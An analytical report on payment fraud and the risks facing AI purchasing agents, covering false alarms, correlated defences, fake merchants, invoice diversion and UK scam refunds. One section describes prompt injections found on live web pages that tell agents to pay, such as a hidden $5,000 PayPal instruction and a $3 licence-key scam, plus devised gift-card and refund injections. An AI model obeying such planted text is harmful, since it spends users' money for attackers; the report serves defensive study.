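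Figures on false declines, the honest payments that a system refuses, are much scarcer than figures on fraud. A customer whose card fails may use another one, and has no reason to file a claim. Delamaire (2009), in a review of detection methods, raised the wrongful treatment of genuine customers as an ethical problem. Companies more often publish relative improvements. Visa (2026) advertises that its new score for transfers between bank accounts cuts over 50% more fraud, with over 40% fewer unnecessary alerts. Without the starting levels, it is impossible to tell how many honest customers the system still troubles, and the percentages do not apply to card payments.

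### Why most alarms are false

Even a good scoring system produces mostly false alarms, because fraud is rare. Take 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A system that catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | **10,890** | **989,110** | **1,000,000** |

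Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms (8.3%) are real. Catching 99% of fraud instead of 90% would raise that share only to 9.0%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. When fraud is this rare, whether people can trust an alarm depends mostly on how often honest payments are flagged.

Brause, Langsdorf and Hepp, who worked with real card data, argued that when one payment in a thousand is invalid, no prediction success below 99.9% is acceptable. Accuracy alone is still a poor measure, since a system that approved every payment would be 99.9% accurate and catch no fraud.

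A high share of false alarms can be acceptable if each alarm is easy to check. A bank can text a customer "Was this you?", which costs the bank little and takes the customer a few seconds. Refusing all 10,890 flagged payments would be more disruptive. Asking users to approve every order flagged by a fraud check would make a purchasing agent less convenient, and users who find that eleven out of twelve warnings are mistaken may start approving orders without looking.

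For very small payments, human review can cost more than the fraud. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, studied agents that buy online services through x402, where the median payment was $0.007. A $1 review would cost about 143 times that. In their model, checking individual payments became worthwhile when the median payment reached about $0.05. Individual checks therefore make sense for an agent buying a kettle, but not for one buying thousands of tiny data requests. For agents of the second kind, Srivastava and Paul suggest a review once enough evidence against the agent has built up.

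### Three defences that miss the same attacks

Payment firms rarely rely on one check. The usual argument for using several is that an attack has to get through all of them. If three defences each miss 20% of attacks and fail independently, all three will miss only 0.8% of attacks (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

Now suppose that one attack in ten defeats all three defences at once, while each defence still misses 20% of attacks overall. Half of each defence's misses then come from these shared failures. Among the other 90% of attacks, each defence must miss one in nine, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. If those remaining misses are independent, the three defences together miss

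0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10.1%.

The system whose defences share a weakness lets through more than twelve times as many attacks as the one whose defences are independent, although testing each defence on its own would give the same results for both. Adding a fourth defence with the same weakness would lower the share of attacks that get through only to 10.0%. Adding instead a much cruder check that caught half of all attacks, independently of the other three defences, would lower it to 5.1%.

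Shared failures are likely when the defences are copies of one model, because the copies have the same weights and a page that misleads one will probably mislead another. Suppose a company uses one model to choose the water filter, to search the seller's page for hidden instructions, and to review the final order. The false statement that the manufacturer has discontinued the cheaper filter could get past all three copies. Giving each copy different instructions would reduce the overlap without removing it. Even three unrelated models might accept the lie if they all read the same page and none checked the manufacturer's catalogue. The one-in-ten figure is an illustration, and the real proportion of shared failures could be higher or lower.

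An attacker who finds a page that deceives one copy of a popular agent can also expect it to deceive the copies that many other customers use. Human shoppers differ in what they know and how suspicious they are, so a scam that works on one may fail on the next. The attacker can also test pages on a private account first, where no merchant or bank would count the failed attempts. Defenders do have one advantage, because a card network can see a sudden run of orders from one company's agents to a little-known shop before any customer complains.

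Adding defences also adds false alarms. If three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of honest payments independently, together they flag almost 3%. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of payments, together sent 47% to review. Independent detectors would have sent 52%, so the alarms overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance. They avoided this high review rate by setting one threshold for the combined score.

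### When an attack is profitable

A defence does not have to stop every attack if it makes attacking unprofitable. Suppose an attacker makes N attempts, each with success rate s, gain G from a success and cost c per attempt. Setting up a merchant account costs M, which the attacker loses when the acquirer closes the account. The attack is profitable when

N × s × G > N × c + M.

The gain G includes only money the attacker keeps. If the acquirer holds back payouts until most chargebacks have arrived, G can fall close to zero even though agents are still making the purchases.

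The following example uses invented costs of $0.05 per attempt and $500 per merchant account. The two success rates come from the three-layer calculation, and the lower gain shows the effect of a $10 spending cap.

| Success rate | Gain per success | Profit per attempt before account cost | Attempts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | $40 | $0.27 | 1,852 |
| 10.1% | $40 | $3.99 | 126 |
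| 0.8% | $10 | $0.03 | 16,667 |
| 10.1% | $10 | $0.96 | 521 |

The cap cuts each victim's loss by three-quarters, but at the higher success rate the attacker still makes a profit after 521 attempts. Whether the account stays open that long depends on the acquirer. Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard requires acquirers to begin investigating within 72 hours once signs of a scam reach a set risk level. If ten agents an hour visited the shop and the acquirer closed the account after 72 hours, the attacker would get 720 attempts. That is enough for a profit in both rows with a 10.1% success rate, but not in either row with a 0.8% rate.

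The user also needs a cap on total spending per day or month, because an attacker who charges the same agent $9 five times takes $45 despite a $10 limit on each purchase. Even then, the attacker can take a little from each of many users. A cap low enough to make every attack unprofitable might also be too low for ordinary purchases such as a kettle.

Users can already set some of these limits. Mastercard introduced a virtual card for agents in September 2026. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that cardholders can limit the card's spending, restrict the shops it works at or require approval before checkout. Unlike the cap, the list of shops lowers the success rate, because a new counterfeit shop is unlikely to be on it.

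### Scoring a buyer that is software

As the kettle example showed, an agent's typing and browsing reveal little about the customer. Its device and location are also less informative, because an agent running on its provider's servers may share a network address with thousands of others. In some card data, late-night purchases are more likely to be fraudulent, but an agent might order at 3 a.m. because the price has just dropped.

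Greg Ulrich, Mastercard's chief AI and data officer, told a conference in July 2026 that the company had built its risk framework over decades to treat bots as a sign of fraud, and now had to change it to let some of them pay (Renascence, *Mastercard Rebuilds Fraud Logic for Agentic AI Payments*, 2026).

Fraud checks that count repeated attempts also need to change. Mastercard (2026) expects agents that buy services from each other to make continuous, rapid chains of payments, some of them tiny, a pattern that resembles a thief testing stolen card numbers. Honest agents also retry when a payment fails. In Srivastava and Paul's simulated traffic, about a fifth of payments failed, a rate taken from real settlements, and agents retried 70% of the failures. The researchers' detectors flagged only 11% of the sessions in which an attack involved an abnormal rate of payments.

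The user's spending history still helps, but it helps less when an agent compares hundreds of shops and chooses one the user has never visited. Payment companies are adding new evidence to replace what they lost. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, for example, gives merchants a signed indication that a trusted agent wants to look at or buy a product, and data to help them recognise the customer. Stripe's *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* describes tokens that carry risk estimates, including the likelihood that a card is stolen or that the buyer will dispute the charge fraudulently.

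Like Web Bot Auth signatures, this information helps an honest shop recognise agents it wants to serve, but it does not show when a dishonest shop has deceived an agent.

The two large card networks, Visa and Mastercard, offered tools for agent risk in 2026 and were working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*). Mastercard then added "trust and intelligence services" to its Agent Pay programme on September 30 (PYMNTS, 2026, *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments*). Neither network appears to have published detection or false-alarm rates for these tools, on real or simulated agent payments. There has also been little time to collect labels, because Mastercard's first agent payment took place in 2025 (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

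Researchers have instead used simulations. In *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, Ogunsusi (2026) started with about 1.3 million artificial card payments and assigned many of them to 1,422 simulated agents, each with an identity, a trust level, a spending limit and a set of permitted purchases. Ogunsusi, who works on fraud risk at American Express, then added 12,317 attack payments of five types. Ogunsusi's system combined a fraud score, based partly on the customer's past behaviour, with rules about what each agent could do.

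Behavioural features raised the average F1 score from 52.1% to 67.5%. This score balances the share of frauds caught against the share of alarms that are real. Adding features about the agent raised it only to 69.5%.

The system detected every simulated purchase outside an agent's permitted scope and every misuse of delegated authority. This is expected, because the data recorded what each agent was allowed to do and the rules rejected violations. The system detected only 72.3% of attacks through a compromised agent, meaning a legitimate agent that someone had manipulated or taken over, and its final policy approved 27.3% of them without review. Of the five attack types, this one is most like a false page deceiving a purchasing agent.

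The policy approved 34.9% of fraudulent payments and flagged the other 65.1% for review or rejection, along with 1.03% of honest payments. At those rates, if one payment in every thousand were fraudulent, only about 6% of flagged payments would be fraud. The flagged fraud made up 82.7% of the total value of fraud, so the fraudulent payments that got through were smaller on average. A tight spending cap could therefore push attackers towards the small payments that this kind of score is more likely to miss.

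The experiment shows that the calculations can work on data with these patterns. It provides little evidence about deceived agents in practice, because the simulated agents were records attached to card payments and never read a web page or chose a product.

Srivastava and Paul, of the company Gordon AI, used somewhat more realistic data. They generated artificial payments from summaries of 1,647 real service operations and 1,068 real settlements, then tested their detectors on 20 kinds of fraud. They set the threshold using only honest payments, aiming to flag no more than 10% of them. The detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions and did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds of fraud. Each kind had only about 30 examples, so its detection rate could be off by 19 percentage points either way.

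The detectors caught only 3% of sellers that were who they claimed to be but charged 15% to 70% more than they had quoted, because about one honest purchase in seven also cost at least 15% more than its quote. The detectors also caught only 6% of attacks that substituted a different payee, which is closer to a spoofed merchant.

Srivastava and Paul consider the seller's history the most promising unused evidence. Jurgovsky's finding that customer history was more useful does not rule this out, because ordinary card fraud usually involves an impostor using someone else's card. When an agent is deceived, the customer is genuine but the seller may not be. A seller who raises prices slowly can make an overcharge look normal in one agent's purchase record. Distorting an outside record of the prices advertised to every buyer is harder, because the seller would have to raise the price for everyone.

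## Investigations of fake merchants, false invoices and attacks on agents in use

Payment data reveal little about who a seller really is. Researchers, security firms and prosecutors have learned more by buying from criminal sellers, examining their servers and tracing the money. These investigations can prove that an attack is real or that a control stopped a particular seller, but not how common either outcome is, because investigators look where they already suspect fraud and unnoticed fraud is never investigated.

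### Tracing spam to a few banks

Around 2010, huge volumes of junk email advertised pills, replica watches and pirated software. Most defences tried to block the emails or take down the websites. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace.

They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, and visited the domains behind 98% of them. The shops selling these three kinds of goods belonged to 45 affiliate programmes. Each programme supplied the website, took the payment and arranged delivery, while independent spammers brought in customers for a commission.

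The researchers then tried to place 120 orders with prepaid Visa cards. The issuer approved 76 and shared its records, which identified the acquirer for each purchase. There were only 13 acquirers, and three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. That share reflects how much spam promoted each programme, not how much it sold. It also assumes that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which was true of the test purchases with two exceptions.

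Other parts of the business were also concentrated, but sellers could replace them cheaply. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a new domain could cost less than a dollar. By contrast, the researchers found no payment provider willing to open an account in under five days. They kept ordering for four more months. Many programmes changed banks during that time, but only one bank was new to the researchers.

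Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American issuers could blacklist the acquirers that served these sellers and refuse certain online payments to those acquirers. Investigators could update the blacklist with a few test purchases, faster than a seller could find a new bank.

These sellers delivered something for 49 of the 56 orders for which payment went through. A seller that shipped nothing would have faced chargebacks and might have lost its account. The threat of closure is weaker against a spoofed merchant that plans to disappear anyway.

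### Vetting, monitoring and borrowed accounts

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues explain in *Priceless* (2012) that an acquirer is liable for chargebacks if a merchant vanishes, which affects the terms it offers. Before opening an account, the acquirer estimates the likelihood of fraud, fines and chargebacks. Many acquirers refuse online pharmacies. A low-risk shop taking cards in person might pay under 2% of its sales in fees, while a high-risk seller might pay 10% or more.

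Acquirers also commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. With a 180-day holdback, a pharmacy that sells $1 million of pills a month would have about $600,000 held by the bank at any time. It could lose all of that if the bank closed the account for misconduct, which makes it much harder for the attacker to break even.

Once the account is open, the acquirer and the card network watch its chargebacks, but sellers can manipulate the chargeback rate. McCoy and colleagues cite research on sellers of fake antivirus software, who used refunds to keep their monthly rate below the level that would trigger scrutiny. A low rate can therefore mean that the seller refunds customers who complain.

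A seller can also avoid vetting by running its sales through another merchant's account, a practice called factoring or transaction laundering. The issuer then sees the approved merchant's name and business type. In one test purchase, a seller of pirated software took payment through a Spanish car rental agency's account. A purchasing agent could notice that the business charging the card is not the shop it visited, but honest marketplaces and payment processors cause the same mismatch.

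### What happened when banks closed the accounts

By 2012, McCoy and colleagues could study the effects of account closures. Over about two years, they attempted 676 orders from 40 programmes, 25 selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling pirated software. The 429 successful orders went through 30 acquirers, all on the Visa network.

Brand owners had also begun making undercover purchases. They sent the evidence to the card networks, which identified the acquirer and told it to act or face fines. McCoy and colleagues obtained records of roughly 170 such complaints, against more than 25 programmes. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account fell out of use within 30 days.

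The researchers then checked what happened when they next bought from the same programme, comparing accounts that had drawn a complaint with accounts that had fallen out of use for other reasons.

| Next purchase from the programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
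| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints were strongly associated with a change of bank, but much less with whether the programme could still take payments (21% against 18%).

The average combines different results for the two kinds of goods. Among software accounts, purchases stopped succeeding after 6 of 16 complaints, compared with 8 of 44 closures without a complaint. Among pharmaceutical accounts, they stopped after 4 of 32 complaints, compared with 26 of 141 closures without a complaint. McCoy and colleagues attribute the success against software to a persistent campaign that covered every programme and pursued each new account. One forum user wrote that "all OEM affiliate programs have closed", where "OEM" is the trade's name for pirated software.

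These numbers are small, and some orders may have failed because the sellers recognised the researchers. Still, the forum posts and the programmes' own announcements support the same conclusion as the purchases. Even a programme that was forced to move to another bank probably forfeited a holdback that could exceed $1 million, while a test purchase cost a few tens of dollars.

### How the sellers adapted

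Some sellers tried to keep investigators out. Fourteen pharmaceutical programmes phoned customers before processing an order, and others demanded a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. These checks also drove away real customers. After one programme began asking new buyers for photo ID, one of its marketers complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

Under the complaints procedure, only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of its products. Two programmes selling counterfeit software kept their bank accounts by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to sell other companies'.

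Others hid what they sold. Each card payment carries a code for the merchant's type of business, and in 2010 close to 90% of the pharmaceutical purchases in the study had the correct code. In June 2011 Visa classified pharmacies as high-risk and toughened its fines. Over the last eight months of the study, almost half of the pharmaceutical purchases carried a false code, such as cosmetics or groceries, and in the last two months closer to 70% did. A fraud score that relies on this code would have become less accurate just as the rules became stricter.

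Sellers that lost card processing also tried money transfers, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. By all accounts, none of these worked for the software sellers. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, later found that action against payment accounts could also limit criminal services that knock websites offline for a fee.

Bitcoin's failure in 2012 may not be repeated with purchasing agents. Few shoppers knew how to use it then, but an agent with a funded cryptocurrency wallet can pay through a protocol such as x402 as easily as by card. A seller paid that way may have no acquirer to vet it, withhold its revenue or close its account.

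### Fake shops that send nothing

Since those studies, investigators have uncovered much larger networks of shops that exist only to take money and card details. *BogusBazaar* (Marx, 2024) describes one that the firm Security Research Labs investigated. It had used more than 75,000 domains, of which about 22,500 were active in April 2024. Since 2021, its shops had processed more than a million orders, worth over $50 million, from some 850,000 victims. Some payments failed, so the thieves took less than $50 million through the shops, but they could also make money from the stolen card details.

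The shops offered well-known brands of shoes and clothing at low prices, and could steal from the same customer twice. A fake payment page first recorded the card number and displayed an error message. The shop then sent the customer to a working payment page, which charged the card for goods that usually never arrived. A single-merchant payment token would have limited only the first theft.

The network ran like a franchise, with a core team supplying servers and software and other criminals managing the shops. A typical server hosted about 200 shops. If a provider blocked a payment page, the operators could replace it without changing the shop that used it. Closing one merchant account therefore did less damage to this network than it had to the pill sellers, unless the payment company also traced the other shops on the same servers.

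The criminals also preferred expired domains that already had a good reputation with Google. A purchasing agent that trusted a shop because its address was old or ranked well in search results would have relied on evidence the criminals had bought. Search engines, hosting companies and payment providers can more easily find clues such as shared servers, because they see many shops.

A newer network appears to be even larger. ThaiCERT's *DoppelCart Fake Online Store Network Uses More Than 119,000 Domains* (2026) reports that researchers at the firm Nebty found that more than 105,000 of the network's fake stores were still active. Some load product photographs directly from the real brand's servers, so checking that the images are genuine would not expose the stores. They can also pass a victim's one-time banking password to the thieves while it is still valid. The number of domains does not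 measure how many people lost money.

It is less clear whether anyone has built such shops to deceive agents. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) warns of counterfeit merchants that pass automated checks and attract agents with very low prices, but it presents them as a scenario and gives no count of cases. It also reports a 25% rise over six months in malicious transactions started by bots. That figure covers software used by criminals and does not measure how often legitimate agents are deceived.

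Visa uncovered a network of fraudulent websites with AI chatbots that posed as customer support. The chatbots could keep victims talking for days or weeks and discourage them from contacting their banks. This delays the chargebacks that merchant monitoring depends on.

### False bank details for genuine debts

Between 2013 and 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, diverted more than $120 million that two American internet companies owed to a real supplier, according to *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*, a December 2019 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Bloomberg's *Scammer Gets Five Years for $120 Million Theft From Facebook and Google* identifies the victims, and Sophos' *Man jailed for $122 million scam that fooled Google and Facebook* names the supplier as Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese hardware maker.

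The fraud had four parts:

1. Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia with the same name as the supplier, and opened accounts for it at banks in Latvia and Cyprus.
2. Emails that appeared to come from the supplier's staff asked the victims to send what they owed to those accounts.
3. Once the money arrived, he quickly moved it on to accounts in several other countries.
4. Banks received forged invoices, contracts and letters, some with fake company stamps, to explain the large transfers.

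The standard defence against false invoices is to match each one against the order and the delivery record. Suppose a company orders 1,000 circuit boards at $500 each, receives 900 and gets an invoice for all 1,000. Matching the three documents reveals the $50,000 overcharge. Matching also exposes invoices for goods that nobody ordered.

Matching the documents would not have exposed this fraud, because the supplier had delivered goods and was owed the money, and only the destination of the payment was false. Comparing the account name with the supplier's name would not have helped either, because Rimasauskas had given his company the same name.

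Calling the supplier on a number already on file probably would have exposed the fraud, because the fraudsters could write convincing emails but did not control the supplier's telephone. The number has to come from earlier records, since one given in the email could connect to the fraudsters.

A company can also separate duties, so that the employee who changes a supplier's bank details cannot approve payments to that supplier. This makes theft by a dishonest employee harder, but it helps against deception only if the second employee checks the new account independently. If both employees rely on the same false email, the payment can still go through, just as several copies of one model can accept the same false web page.

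| Control | Invoice for goods nobody ordered | Genuine debt, false bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Match order, delivery and invoice | Catches it | Misses it |
| Compare the account name with the supplier's | Misses it if the names match | Missed it here, since the names matched |
| Call the supplier on a known number | Catches it if the supplier is real | Catches it |
| Separate duties | Catches it if the second person checks the order | Catches it only if the second person checks the account |

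The prosecutors' account does not describe the companies' internal checks, so the table shows what each control should do rather than what it did at Google or Facebook. The case shows that this kind of deception can work repeatedly on large, technically sophisticated firms. A judge sentenced Rimasauskas to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution.

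A purchasing agent that pays regular bills could face the same deception, such as an email falsely claiming that a plumber has changed banks. The agent's software could save the account details from the first confirmed payment and block any change until the user has checked it with the plumber on a known phone number.

This protection depends on having dealt with the payee before. An agent visiting a kettle shop for the first time has no saved account or telephone number for it, so the evidence has to come from someone else, such as the acquirer that vetted the merchant.

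### Prompt injections on public web pages

Security researchers have begun searching the web for text written to manipulate AI agents. Three things are easy to confuse in their reports:

- **Text found** means that a page contains an injected instruction.
- **An attempt made** means that an agent able to pay has actually read the instruction.
- **Money lost** means that the agent obeyed, the payment went through and nobody recovered it.

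Scans of web pages measure only the first.

The broadest scan came from Google in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Most early matches were false alarms, because research papers and security articles quote injections to explain them. SecurityWeek reports that Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove these.

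The remaining examples included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine manipulation, harmless guidance and some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as writing that it "did not observe significant amounts of advanced attacks". Google's researchers inferred that attackers had not yet used published techniques on a large scale.

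The scan looked for known patterns, so it could miss an attack with new wording, and it could not catch a plausible lie like the one about the water filter. It left out social media, and a public archive contains no private emails. A website can also show an archive's crawler a different page from the one it shows a shopping agent.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases from live websites. Four aimed at payments. One page tried to get agents to buy a subscription, another to make a donation, and a third to buy a pair of running shoes. The fourth hid an instruction to send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

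Unauthorised transactions made up 6.2% of the attackers' aims in all of Unit 42's detections. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. These are shares of the injections that Unit 42 found, so they do not measure the proportion of web pages or purchases affected. Unit 42 had little information about which attacks succeeded, so it rated severity by what the attacker wanted, and a payment injection could be rated "high severity" even if nobody paid.

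In its data, the injected text was in plain view on the page in 37.8% of detections, so a filter that removed only hidden text would have left those instructions in place.

Separate reports can count the same attack twice. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites, two of which involve payments. One of these two is the $5,000 instruction, on the same website that Unit 42 reported. Sewani considers it ready for immediate use because it specifies the amount, the payment link and the steps to follow. But the instruction, which was in a hidden comment, could also be a prank, and the text alone isn't enough to tell.

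Zscaler, another security company, found two live campaigns. One was a payment scam disguised as software documentation, and its creators filled the page with keywords so that it would rank highly when an agent searched for help. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the page contained instructions for agents to buy a $3 licence key. A user is far more likely to overlook a $3 charge than a $5,000 one. The other campaign impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

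The reports from these three companies contain six distinct payment injections, excluding the duplicate. These show that people are placing such instructions on public websites, but they can't be used to estimate how common the practice is, because the companies searched different collections of pages and chose which examples to publish.

### From text on a page to lost money

Neither Unit 42 nor Sewani identifies an agent that made a payment because of these pages. Zscaler tested 26 language models on the two campaigns it reported. Four failed to act appropriately on the payment scam, and two misjudged the fake cryptocurrency site. Some models were therefore vulnerable to real attack pages, but these were Zscaler's own tests and do not show that a customer lost money.

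The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, states that the Zscaler campaigns caused financial losses. The summary is labelled "AI generated" and gives neither a victim nor an amount. It is weak evidence of a loss, although a researcher counting database entries might record it as one.

Hypothetical attacks can also be mistaken for real incidents. In another article, Unit 42 describes an injection that adds a hidden $100 gift card to an agent's order, and another that obtains a refund for goods nobody returned. These scenarios, which its staff devised with the help of language models, are useful for testing a checkout but are not cases of fraud.

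The shortage of confirmed losses does not prove that losses are rare. A customer whose agent obeyed a malicious page would probably report an unrecognised charge or missing goods, and the bank would file the dispute under that reason. The bank sees only the payment and the security company only the page, so to connect them an investigator would need the agent's record of what it read before it paid.

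## Deceived payers, and who bears the loss

A bank can check who is paying much more easily than it can check whether the payee is honest. Fake shops and false invoices exploit that gap, as does a web page that deceives a purchasing agent. Britain has unusually full evidence on payments by deceived customers. Its banks publish fraud losses twice a year, and since October 2024 they have had to refund many customers whom criminals tricked into making a bank transfer.

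### Why authentication does not help

Suppose someone sees a second-hand camera advertised for £700 and transfers the money to a seller who has no camera. The buyer unlocks the banking app with a fingerprint, enters the seller's account details and confirms the amount. Every security check works correctly, because the buyer wants to pay this person. The buyer is wrong about the camera, which the bank has no information about.

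In British statistics, this is called authorised push payment fraud, because the payer "pushes" the money out of the account. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance figures showing that authorised scams took £316 million in 138,345 cases in the first half of 2026. Losses rose 22% from a year earlier, and cases rose 25%. Losses from unauthorised fraud fell 2% to £343.5 million, so the two kinds now cost almost the same.

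Purchase scams, like the one with the camera, are the closest match for the frauds a shopping agent is likely to meet. They made up about 69% of the authorised cases but only £66 million of the losses, or roughly £690 a case. Investment scams accounted for £126.3 million in far fewer cases.

### How thieves obtain one-time codes

Some fraudsters try to steal the customer's credentials instead of a single payment. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about cybercrime, describes text messages that offer reward points from a phone company. The link leads to a fake website, which asks for the victim's name, address and card details. The thieves then try to add the card to an Apple or Google wallet on their own phone. To confirm the request, the bank sends the real customer a one-time code, which the fake website also asks for. A victim who enters the code, thinking it will release the points,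 has linked the card to the thieves' phone.

The thieves can now pay without asking the victim for anything more. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that some gangs load several stolen wallets onto one phone and sell these phones in bulk for hundreds of dollars each. The victim never approved the purchases, and UK Finance (2026) discusses the method under unauthorised fraud. But the method depends on deceiving the customer, as a scam does.

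The consumer group Which? argues that just warning customers not to share passcodes will not solve the problem. Customers can read a numeric code out to anyone, but they have nothing to read out if they approve the request in the bank's own app. An agent that can open the user's messages could also pass on a code, with no person there to question why a phone company needed it.

### Checking the payee's name

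British banks used to send a transfer to whatever account number the payer entered, without checking that the name matched the account. A service called Confirmation of Payee now checks this before the money leaves. The payer learns whether the name matches, nearly matches or does not match, and can usually go ahead anyway.

The check helps against a fraudster who claims to be a builder's firm but gives a stranger's account. It doesn't stop the camera seller, who can give the true name on the account. A fraudster can also use the account of a "mule", someone who receives stolen money for others, and tell the victim that the mule is the company's bookkeeper. Rimasauskas, who diverted payments from Google and Facebook, registered a company under the supplier's name.

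The largest British banking groups introduced name checks from 2020, covering about 90% of transfers, according to the *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics. Consumers still lost £460 million to authorised scams in 2023. The checks were therefore not enough by themselves, but losses might have been higher without them. Frontier thinks most of their effect came before its data begin in April 2023, so its evaluation cannot measure that effect.

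When an agent pays by bank transfer, software could run the check every time and refuse any payment where the names differ. The refusal should be a fixed rule outside the language model, because a seller can use its page to give the model an innocent reason for the mismatch, as scammers do when they coach their victims. Buyers who pay by card have no direct equivalent of this check.

### Warnings and delays

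A bank that suspects a scam can warn the customer, call them or hold the payment while it investigates. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a transfer for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

Some banks told Frontier that they had stopped warning customers based only on the amount. They now choose warnings according to the type of scam, the payment and the customer. In risky cases, specialist staff speak to the customer directly, which the banks call "breaking the spell". This is hard because the scammer may already have told the victim to expect the call and coached them on what to say.

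The evidence that these measures work is thin, mostly because banks introduced them together. One firm in the evaluation added new fraud models, holds on risky payments, monitoring of incoming money, clearer name-check messages and more warning screens. Its losses were around 50% below its forecast, even though its payments grew quickly. The result is encouraging, but the forecast was the firm's own, and nobody can tell how much the warnings contributed.

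UK Finance found that in 2025, losses fell by 12% in scams where criminals pose as a bank or the police, but rose by 20% in purchase scams. Warnings may explain part of the difference, since they should work better against the first type. A bank can tell customers that it never asks them to move money to a "safe account", but it can't know whether the camera a customer wants to buy exists. Criminals may also have switched to purchase scams for other reasons.

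Delays burden honest customers, but Frontier found extra friction mainly on riskier payments, such as transfers abroad, and no clear sign that people used bank transfers less.

Delaying payments may suit agents better than people. A scammer can keep a person on the phone until the money has gone, but an agent's order for something like a kettle can usually wait an hour. The delay helps only if someone uses it to get new evidence, such as other buyers' complaints or the seller's record with the bank that processes its card payments.

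### The British refund rule

Before October 2024, many large banks followed a voluntary code on refunding scam victims. In 2023 the firms that had signed it refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, and most of the others refunded far less. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) then made refunds compulsory on these terms:

- The customer's bank must normally pay the refund within five business days, and the bank that received the money bears half the cost.
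- The maximum is £85,000 per claim, and the customer's bank may deduct up to £100.
- The bank may refuse if the customer did not take enough care, for example by paying attention to relevant warnings and reporting the scam promptly. It may not use this exception, or make the deduction, if a customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.
- The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that pay through Faster Payments, the British system for near-instant transfers, or CHAPS, which handles large same-day transfers.
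- Card payments, transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and disputes with genuine sellers over quality or delivery fall outside it. So do transfers between two accounts at the same bank, as Which? (2026) points out.

If the camera buyer's bank makes the full deduction, the buyer gets back £600 of the £700, and each bank bears £300. The receiving bank's half was the larger change, because under the voluntary code the payer's bank often gave refunds, but the bank that had opened an account for the criminal generally paid nothing.

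Official results are good for claims that meet the terms. According to the regulator's own figures (PSR, 2026), victims received 88% of the money lost in such claims between October 2024 and March 2026. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. But only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims qualified.

Frontier used a broader measure that includes confirmed scams outside the rule, and found that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because the firms recorded claims differently.

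### Whether the rule reduced scams

A refund moves a loss from the customer to the banks but doesn't reduce it. The stronger argument for the refund rule is that banks would prevent more scams if they had more to lose.

Frontier tested this with a survey, 25 interviews and data from 23 payment firms, which handle 95% of Faster Payments. After allowing for a regular summer peak, it found that the monthly value of scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a drop of £73 million a year. As a share of the money sent, losses fell from 1.81 to 1.16 basis points.

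UK Finance nevertheless reported a 19% increase for 2025. The figures differ mainly because Frontier counts a scam when the money leaves the account, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. When Frontier arranged its data by claim date and left out investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed.

Late reporting probably does not explain all of the later rise, because most cases in the first half of 2026 were purchase scams, which victims usually discover when the parcel does not arrive. Frontier had already seen the number of scam payments rise again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly in low-value scams. The 21% fall therefore covers only one year, and losses may not have stayed that low.

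The rule applied to the whole country at once, so the fall in 2024–25 could also have had other causes. Frontier therefore compared firms. Those with the most fraud before the rule had the most to lose from it, and they improved the most.

| Change in scams as a share of transfers | Five firms with the highest rates before the rule | Five firms with the lowest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Scam money received | Down 52% to 94% | Down 23% at most, with no fall at some firms |
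| Scam money sent | Down 43% to 88% | Between a 36% fall and a 64% rise |

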